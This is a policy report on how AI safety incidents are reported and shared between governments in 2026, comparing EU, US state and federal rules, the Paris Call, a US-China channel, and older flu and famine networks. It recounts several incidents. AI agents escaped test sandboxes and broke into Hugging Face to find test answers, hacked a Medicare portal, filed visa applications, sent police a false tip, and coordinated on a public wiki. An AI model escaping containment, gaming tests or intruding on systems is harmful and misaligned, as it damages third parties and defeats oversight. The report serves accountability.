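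Australia's AI Safety Institute, the country's member of the testing network, was therefore among the last to know. In the published accounts, neither the network nor the US government passed on a warning. A change in US policy would not have affected this report, which depended on OpenAI deciding to search its old records and then to write.

### How companies find out

OpenAI searched those records because of an earlier accident. On 9 July, during a test of hacking skills, one of its agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get from its test environment to the open internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

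OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier runs, using AI to flag material for people to examine, and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic, apparently prompted by the same accident, checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

Both companies found incidents months late, by going back through logs. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the delay before discovery, but a duty to monitor models as they run might have. Six companies have promised similar monitoring under a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of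 the month to monitor model safety.

Outsiders sometimes find an incident that a company has not made public. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave links and answers for one another. They sometimes tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The researchers could do this because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Nobody outside Services Australia or OpenAI could have reconstructed the Medicare breach that way.

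### What counts as serious

Once a company has found an incident, the law may leave it a lot of room to decide that no report is due.

The EU's AI Act defines a reportable incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms (quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission, 2025). These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report such incidents to the AI Office. Under a separate duty, providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit checks, must report them to national authorities.

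The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch agrees with the official about Hugging Face but warns that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty (Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

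The other gap is that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about an incident known as RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki, though the Commission would not say when.

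California's SB 53 has a higher threshold for reporting. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and exposed mainly aggregate statistics, so it would probably not have qualified.

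### Deadlines in December 2026

| Rule | Report goes to | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force; the Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days at most, sooner for the gravest cases | High-risk requirements postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
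| California, SB 53 | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal law | – | None | Bills only |

In Europe, a company's deadline for reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose AI model depends on the type of harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. The Act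 only requires a report without undue delay.

For a death or damage to infrastructure, the reporting period begins once there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause. A company that waits until it is certain can take weeks to report.

Lawmakers can weaken a reporting duty without repealing it, as they did by postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission had expected providers of high-risk systems to start reporting in August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates. The regulation did not postpone the duty on general-purpose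 models, which matters more to the testing network.

The EU's reporting duty also applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, so it gives a government outside the United States a legal claim to a report, whatever the US government wants. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July break-ins before announcing them publicly, EU officials said in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, even though the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But the duty does not require reports to governments outside the EU, so if OpenAI had told the EU about the Medicare breach in August, Australia might still have heard nothing.

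The state laws have a similar limit. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments.

### The White House demand

No US federal law or rule requires AI companies to report safety incidents, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. But on 9 October 2026, the White House told the companies to report them.

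In late September, Anthropic found that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. None went through. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, and the department said its systems were not hacked. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had created five days earlier, responded with a statement telling all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*,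 called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

The statement cited national security and a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the accord they signed in late September. The accord is a weak legal basis because it is a one-page document that sets out what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do and does not legally compel them to change their behaviour, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Trump called it "morally binding". Lee and Hedlin add that it contains no deadlines and no duty to notify regulators, and that the task force is not a regulator.

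Later remarks by the task force's leaders suggest that they knew this. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, said it was still working out a reporting process, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory requirements. It has until about 1 February 2027 to send Trump its recommendations. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, said it would work through existing law and agencies such as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, legal experts said this would be difficult because the laws on hacking and product liability were not written with AI models in mind.

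Companies may comply anyway. They saw in June how quickly the government could cut off a model, and few would want to hide an incident from officials who could do it again. But the next task force, or the same one with other priorities, could drop the demand without asking Congress. Even if every company complied, other governments might not be warned. The statement's call for openness covers "the entities involved and the public", which could include a foreign agency whose website an AI agent has attacked, but the statement does not mention other governments.

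Congress could strengthen the duty to report incidents. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill lists attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, so it covers some cases where nobody has been harmed yet. It would let the department share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

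Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports of safety incidents but would also replace state laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If it passed, a later Congress or a lax regulator could weaken reporting across the country at once, because the states would no longer have their own requirements. Both parties support rules for the most advanced models, but the Democrats have won Congress while a Republican holds the White House, and the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

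### Singapore asks to hear at once

Governments without such laws have had to ask the companies directly. On 13 October Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened.

OpenAI answered two days later. Lehane promised that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" it had identified an incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

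The promise is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI decides when it is confident. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company could have spent the following month becoming confident without breaking such a promise. Lehane is right that some governments prefer a thorough analysis while others want to know at once, and an early report will sometimes be a false alarm. A short first notice followed by updates, as in the EU's code, would serve both kinds of government.

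According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Australian government signalled after the breach that new national standards might make companies report when their AI hacks someone by mistake. OpenAI said it would support binding rules and, eventually, international standards similar to those for reporting software flaws. It is also working on reporting protocols with Australia, which plans an AI safety law for 2027.

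Singapore asked for details of incidents in general, but OpenAI promised only to contact the agencies and organisations affected. If an agent attacked a hospital in Japan, Singapore would have a strong interest in knowing how the agent got in, but OpenAI's promise would not commit it to telling Singapore. For incidents found in its review of old records, OpenAI names affected organisations publicly only if they agree, and otherwise publishes only a general account.

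### Public collections

Anyone can consult the public databases of AI incidents, and these databases can add a case without any government's agreement. A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which, unlike the OECD's news-based AI Incidents Monitor, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors check submissions against published reports.

Neither database could have warned Australia about the Medicare breach, because there was nothing to collect until it became news on 24 September, five days after the prime minister's office heard about it. The databases will also miss incidents that a company settles quietly with the victim, and they may lack the details a defender needs when OpenAI describes an incident only in general terms.

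Public disclosures are more useful for finding patterns. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had entered systems they were not supposed to reach, in several cases during tests. An institute that compared those cases could check its own test environments for the same weaknesses without seeing any confidential reports.

The OECD's common reporting framework is a list of questions about an incident, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The European Commission has tried to align its reporting rules for high-risk systems with the framework and the monitor. That would make a European report easier for a Japanese or Canadian official to use, but someone would still have to decide to send it.

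### Where a change of policy can break the chain

| Link | Depends mainly on | How a change of policy could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Company notices the incident | Company practice | The White House stops pressing for the audits in its voluntary accord |
| Company judges its severity | Company practice, within legal definitions | Lawmakers narrow a definition or postpone a duty |
| American company tells US authorities | State law for the gravest cases; otherwise political pressure | Congress overrides state laws, or the White House drops its demand |
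| American company tells the EU | Law | The EU amends the Act or does not enforce it |
| American company tells another affected country | Company practice | Washington asks the company to wait |
| One government warns another | Goodwill | Ministers decide to keep the report to themselves |
| Receiving agency passes it on | The agency's own procedures | A reorganisation leaves nobody watching the inbox |

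The US government has not publicly asked companies to delay incident reports to foreign governments. But it could insist on seeing reports first, as it did with new models in September, if an incident revealed a dangerous ability. A company that agreed to wait would risk a fine in the EU, while in Australia or Singapore it would, for now, mainly risk angering the government.

The warning from one government to another is the step with the least legal support, because none of the laws compared here requires it. A government also cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Lee and Hedlin argue that the leading companies in both countries do not yet give their own governments the information those governments would need to use it.

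## The incident-sharing agreements of 2026

None of the reporting laws compared so far requires one government to warn another about an AI incident. In the autumn of 2026, governments tried to fill that gap in three ways. France asked the G7 to set up a group that would test models and share information about incidents, and hoped to persuade the United States to join. When that failed, France went ahead with other governments and several American companies in the Paris declaration of 9 November. The United States and China had agreed in September to open a channel between them for AI incidents.

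### Waiting for the United States in the G7

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In May 2026 its ministers agreed to discuss AI safety and how to assess the risks. A month later, at Évian, the leaders promised closer coordination on the most advanced models, but the work they ordered was mainly economic. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

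France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted to go further. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level group. Members would have tested advanced models and told one another about risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, which relays a Politico Europe report.

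On 4 November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the effort had not succeeded. She said the United States was not prepared to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official objected that the body France had proposed lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would create "unnecessary bureaucracy". *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (To Pontiki, 2026) adds that the official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings the US government and industry together.

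The objection has some merit on testing, because Canada, France, Japan, Britain, the United States and the EU already belong to the testing network, and a G7 group could have duplicated its work. The objection is much weaker on incidents, because no existing body has the job of passing warnings between governments. The Super Intelligence Force can press American companies to report to the US government, but that does not get those reports to the Japanese or Italian governments.

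A simpler explanation for the refusal is that the United States would have gained less than its partners, because its officials already see new American models early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." The White House did not plan to publish the framework it uses for such reviews, so the other six were waiting on a government whose methods they could not read.

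After the ministers' videoconference on 20 October, France published a summary in its own name. According to the summary, the ministers had considered sharing incident data, creating a high-level group and coordinating more closely on identifying risks. The other governments had not approved the summary as a joint statement, so it does not commit them to anything.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December, the last month of the French G7 presidency. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will then have the most say over what ministers discuss. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations to Trump are due around 1 February. If those recommendations are the assessment the Americans want to finish first, France will no longer hold the presidency when they are ready to answer.

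France could still find out in December how serious the objection about bureaucracy is. It could drop the testing role and propose only that each government name an office to send and receive incident notices, with no new staff or meetings. If the United States refused, that would suggest that the administration objects to sharing the information in any form.

### Going ahead with the Paris Call

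Five days after Le Hénanff's hearing, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives, researchers and civil society representatives, in person and by video. The meeting ended with a declaration called the Paris Call. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented it as the first text to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. But the declaration cites safety commitments that companies had already made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It seems newer for governments and developers to sign the same promises.

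Those promises vary a good deal in strength. The version published by the Dutch government contains the following.

| Subject | What signatories accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | They are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and call rapid alerts essential | Who runs the alerts, who receives them and how quickly |
| Public repository | They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared repository | Who hosts it, and who decides what is sensitive |
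| Testing network | They recognise the role it can play in making methods and results comparable and accessible across regions | Whether the network will do anything it was not already doing |
| Developers' duties | Companies commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training | How far outside evaluators get in |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels | How they would protect someone employed in another country |
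| Harm across borders | Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | Any common rule on liability |

The section on incidents sets an ambitious scope for sharing, which covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A precursor might be a model's failed attempt to get out of its test environment, which California's law would probably not cover. Signatories also saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, which would help with disputes such as the one over whether OpenAI should have filed a report in Europe about RubyGems.

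But the commitments here are also the weakest. Signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, so a government that received a serious report and told nobody would not clearly have violated its commitments.

The repository is a firmer promise, and it could help countries a lot if they can't afford many tests of their own. Global News suggests that comparable results would also clarify the cryptic warnings that companies give about their own models. The declaration says the repository could include attack protocols used in testing, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. None of these would warn a government that an agent is inside one of its systems. The details that a defender needs in the first hours are often too sensitive to publish, so the repository can't also serve as an alert system.

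Whistleblower channels might sometimes be faster than official reporting. An employee with a safe way to contact the Australian government could have shortened the delay between OpenAI learning of the Medicare breach and telling Australia. However, most people who know about such incidents work in the United States, where a promise from France or Canada offers them little protection against their employer.

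The testing network appears only in the part on evaluation. The leaders endorsed it by name, which may help its institutes defend their budgets at home, but they did not ask it to pass on incident reports.

### Who signed and who only took part

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories one day apart. The Canadian version, the Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), came first and notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the statement was "being updated".

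| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, published that evening by the German news agency dpa-AFX, counts them among the participants but not the signatories. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says that Andy Burnham joined the call but does not mention a signature. Global News, however, names Japan as one of the first governments to endorse the text. The three governments most likely added their names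 shortly afterwards, although the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November.

The wording differs too. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) make a substantial addition, "verification", which would mean checking that companies or governments do what they have promised. One government or organisation normally keeps a treaty's official text and list of parties. The Paris Call has no such arrangement, and a new minister who wanted to know exactly what the country had accepted would find at least two versions of the text.

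US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD also joined the meeting. Bessent's presence shows that the administration was willing to listen, but the United States did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to dpa-AFX, the Élysée's list of participants included no official EU representative. This absence is serious because the EU already has a legal right to incident reports from the makers of the most capable models.

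### Can it work without the American government?

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, which gives it one advantage over the failed G7 proposal. The companies usually know about their own incidents before any government does, so other countries could hear from them without waiting for the US government to pass on a report.

That route depends on the companies being free to use it. If the White House repeated its September request to hold back new models from UK AISI, they could comply without obviously breaching the Paris Call, because they agreed to support independent testing only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Their promise on incidents is not qualified in this way, but it sets no deadline, so a company could wait for American officials to finish reviewing a report and still call its warning timely.

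Critics have focused on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content. He expects it to fail, as he says earlier voluntary standards did, because it has no "teeth" and no regulators to follow it up. The French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

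His point about follow-up may be more useful for incident sharing. A penalty for late reporting would not have made anyone read OpenAI's Medicare warning sooner once it had reached the inbox. Sanctions matter more earlier, when a company has to admit to something embarrassing. Each signatory could name a duty office, publish its address and test it with a mock alert without a new law, but the declaration does not call for this.

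Governments also keep a lot of freedom under the text. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This freedom probably made the text easier to sign, but it will make it harder to agree on a common format for results.

### A different group had signed in September

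Several governments missing from Paris had already supported incident sharing in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September. It asks for mandatory testing before release and for mechanisms to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders are among the signatories and that the text does not create the institution or specify the thresholds.

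The two calls together reach most of the testing network:

| Testing network members | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November (Dutch list) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | No |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| South Korea, United States | No | No |

Eight of the ten members have endorsed some form of incident sharing within two months, which is a good sign for anyone who wants the network to take it on. But for now, Singapore and Japan have signed different texts, and neither has made any commitment to the other. Canada is the only member that signed both texts.

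Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may be the next opportunity to bring these groups together. Burnham told Macron on the November call that AI would be at the top of the agenda. By 1 December he had asked UK AISI to develop new international standards with industry and to offer its expertise to other countries, according to El Balad's *كندا*. He had also created a ministerial committee on AI, which he will chair. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan.

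The G20 includes the United States and China, which both stayed out of the two calls, so Britain could raise incident sharing with them there. But the G20 normally adopts its texts by consensus, so if Britain makes incident sharing depend on a joint statement, it will face the same problem France faced in October. Britain would do better to start an arrangement among willing members and use the G20 to invite the rest.

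### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

An agreement between two governments is quicker to reach than one among seven or twenty, and these two have most of the leading developers under their jurisdiction. It can also help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, a purpose the Paris Call hardly addresses. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining where the agent came from and how to block it could prevent retaliation.

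Other countries, such as Australia and Kenya, would be safer if the two powers avoided a confrontation, but they would not receive warnings through a bilateral channel.

The two countries' existing military hotlines are a discouraging precedent. Their defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the couple of times the Americans had used it. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between senior commanders because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

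Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were in office throughout the break in contact in 2022 and 2023, so a change of leaders did not cause it. China cut off contact as a protest, at the moments when the Americans most wanted to talk. An AI channel could be cut off for the same reason, since a serious incident would be likely to start a quarrel.

American and Soviet hotline operators, by contrast, exchanged test messages every hour. Their governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both leaders used it when war broke out in the Middle East in 1967. Regular testing only partly explains this, since both governments feared nuclear war and had strong reasons to answer. But it meant that trained staff were at both ends before the crisis began.

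For an AI channel, these cases suggest putting technical duty officers in charge and having them exchange routine messages, so that an alert does not need a minister's approval. The first message could be short:

- which system the agent has entered, and since when
- whether it is still active
- how the other side can block it
- whom to call for more information.

An incident report need not reveal how the model works or how the developer trained it. Both governments would still hesitate to share one, because a report about a break-in can expose a weakness that the other side's hackers could use, and admitting that a domestic company has lost control of a model is embarrassing. They will find it easiest to share when the harm is still spreading and staying silent would make them look guilty.

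The officers would also need information from the companies, and Lee and Hedlin doubt that the companies tell either government enough. Even officers on duty around the clock could not have reported the Medicare breach until OpenAI found it.

### After the next change of leaders

Of the three countries, France has the earliest guaranteed change of leader, because Macron's mandate expires in 2027 (Euronews, 2026). Trump's term runs until January 2029. Xi has no term limit, though the Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027.

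| Arrangement | New leader in Washington | New leader in Paris | New leader in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 group | Could accept or refuse it afresh, with no agreement to inherit | Could drop a proposal that France no longer has the chair to promote | No direct effect |
| Paris Call | Could sign it, or discourage American companies from honouring it | Could stop organising it; the other governments' signatures would stand | Could sign it |
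| US–China channel | Could stop staffing it, which would end it | No direct effect | Could stop staffing it, which would end it |

The G7 proposal produced the least for a new government to undo, because France secured only a summary of a discussion. Le Hénanff said France would keep working on the issue in Europe through INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, and Inria, a public research institute for digital science. Both could continue the technical work under a new president, but they cannot commit other governments to share anything.

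Macron's departure would be a bigger test for the Paris Call. He convened the meeting, and the signatories did not choose a secretariat or a date to meet again, so a successor could let it fade without withdrawing. If Britain or Canada had taken over the work by then, French indifference would do limited harm, since eight other governments are on the Dutch list. The repository could last longest because it would be public, and other institutes could copy it and keep it going. They have to build it first, and France votes in only a few months.

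The channel between Washington and Beijing has no third member to keep it open, but either side could revive it with a phone call, as the two militaries did after their presidents met in 2023. The military contacts took more than a year to restore, and an AI agent can break into a foreign system in a few hours, so a dangerous incident could happen while the channel is closed.

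## What happened to health, famine and software-security networks

The AI networks are too young to show what a long break in American cooperation would do to them, but older networks offer some evidence. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, governments around the world relied on the United States to help track influenza, forecast famines and keep a catalogue of security flaws in software. The influenza network lost samples but still produced its recommendations on time. The famine network shut down for about five months. The software catalogue came within a day of losing its contract but never stopped working.

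### How the influenza network works

Influenza viruses keep changing, so manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. They need about six months to make it, which means that someone has to choose the strains long before the flu season starts. The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated this work since 1952 through its Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. The system has 152 national influenza centres and a smaller number of specialised laboratories, spread over 130 countries, according to Public Citizen's *The Fate of Flu*. It turns patients' samples into a vaccine recommendation in several steps:

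1. National centres test samples from patients and report the results to WHO's online platforms, such as FluNet, as often as every week. In recent years they have run about 6.7 million tests a year.
2. They send about 20,000 samples a year to larger laboratories called collaborating centres. WHO helps poorer countries pay for the shipping.
3. The collaborating centres read the viruses' genetic sequences and run further tests, some of them on ferrets, to judge which viruses are likely to spread.
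4. Every February and September, WHO brings experts together to review the data. In February they recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next vaccine, and in September for the southern hemisphere's.
5. The specialised laboratories give manufacturers candidate vaccine viruses, which are strains prepared for mass production, and the materials to check each batch.

The United States does a lot of this work. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is one of only five collaborating centres that analyse seasonal flu. It also supplies testing materials to other countries, and by 2017, 83% of the network's foreign laboratories had registered to receive them. But Australia, Britain, China, Japan and Russia also have collaborating centres, according to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), and no national centre needs American permission to collect a sample.

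### The data stop of 2025

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. Withdrawal takes a year, but the order paused American funding at once and recalled American staff. A memo then told CDC officials to stop communicating with WHO. In mid-February CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that WHO had not heard from the CDC since 24 January and that the CDC was no longer sending flu data through FluNet.

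The United States still shared some information. American officials continued to report human infections with unusual flu viruses under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting health threats, and the US agriculture department kept posting data on bird flu in animals. CDC scientists also took part in the February 2025 meeting, although the agency did not confirm this until the first day.

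Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO said the experts would still know about viruses in the United States, because they review six months of data and would have many American samples from before the break. A few weeks of silence therefore did little damage to that year's choice.

The loss of samples from other countries took longer to appear. NPR's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) gives figures from Demetre Daskalakis, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases until he resigned in August. From February to July 2025, the CDC received 427 samples, 60% fewer than in the same months of 2024. The samples came from 12 countries, 65% fewer than before. By the end of August, the CDC had received two candidate vaccine viruses from the network, compared with the usual dozen or so.

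The percentages imply that the CDC received about 1,070 samples from about 34 countries in 2024, or 31 per country. In 2025 it received 36 per country. Countries that kept sending samples therefore sent at least as many on average, and the fall seems to have come from countries that stopped sending any. The CDC lost more geographical coverage than the drop in total samples suggests.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what fewer samples mean for early warning. If a new variant makes up a share *f* of the viruses in circulation and a laboratory examines *n* random samples, its chance of seeing the variant at least once is:

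*P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

| Variant's share of circulating viruses | Chance of seeing it in 1,070 samples | Chance of seeing it in 427 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 57% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A laboratory with fewer samples will still detect common variants but may detect rare ones later. Real samples aren't random, and other collaborating centres were also looking for variants, so the network as a whole lost less than the CDC did.

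The samples stopped coming at least partly because of money. Trump's withdrawal left WHO's budget roughly a billion dollars short, and its fund for shipping samples shrank. Daskalakis also worried that countries might hesitate to share data with the United States after it left. Van Kerkhove confirmed that shipments to all the collaborating centres had fallen, but WHO would not say by how much, so the only precise figures are for the CDC.

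That autumn a new variant called subclade K spread widely and did not match the vaccine. Timing is a simpler explanation for the mismatch than the missing samples. Researchers first reported the variant in October, after manufacturers had made and shipped that season's vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included*. In Canada the vaccine still prevented 37% of subclade K infections serious enough to need medical help.

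### Out of WHO, but still at the meeting

The United States formally left WHO on 22 January 2026, two weeks after Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 other international bodies. A month later, about 50 scientists met in Istanbul to choose the next flu vaccine for the northern hemisphere, and CDC scientists joined them by video. The US health department said the CDC scientists would share data and expertise, and that their participation did not change its position on WHO, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

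The experts replaced all three strains in the vaccine. Flu strains are named after the place the sample came from, and WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) lists one from Missouri and one from Pennsylvania, so American laboratories were evidently still contributing.

By then the flow of samples had recovered, according to WHO. Wenqing Zhang, who heads its work on respiratory threats, said shipments had dropped in 2025 because of a sudden funding gap, but the laboratories' efforts had since increased the number of viruses shared. Many rich countries had paid for their own shipping, which let WHO spend its money on samples from poorer ones. By WHO's account, the recovery took less than a year, but it gave no figures. Daniel Jernigan, a former CDC official who had attended earlier meetings, warned that the increase did not mean things were back to normal.

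Jernigan also thought the Americans would lose influence by attending only remotely, because other scientists would have less reason to choose strains that circulate in the United States. The choice of the Missouri and Pennsylvania strains suggests that the Americans had not yet lost that influence.

The next meeting, in September 2026, also went ahead. WHO (2026) invited representatives of its collaborating centres, regulatory laboratories and national centres, and experts on animal flu. They recommended the same strains for the southern hemisphere as in February, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. CIDRAP does not say whether CDC scientists attended, but in April WHO still counted the American laboratories among its seven collaborating centres. So a government can leave WHO while its laboratories stay in the flu network.

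WHO is also adding collaborating centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong. It expects them to focus on helping poorer countries improve their surveillance, work the CDC had done in more than 70 countries by 2022.

### A famine warning system that went dark

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, began in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia killed nearly a million people. President Ronald Reagan had wanted to know why nobody had warned him. American agencies supplied satellite images and climate data, and analysts combined them with food prices and crop reports to map in detail where hunger was likely to spread. According to NPR's *A respected U.S. famine warning system is 'currently unavailable.' What's the impact?* (2025), the analysts forecast six to nine months ahead so that aid groups had time to buy and move food.

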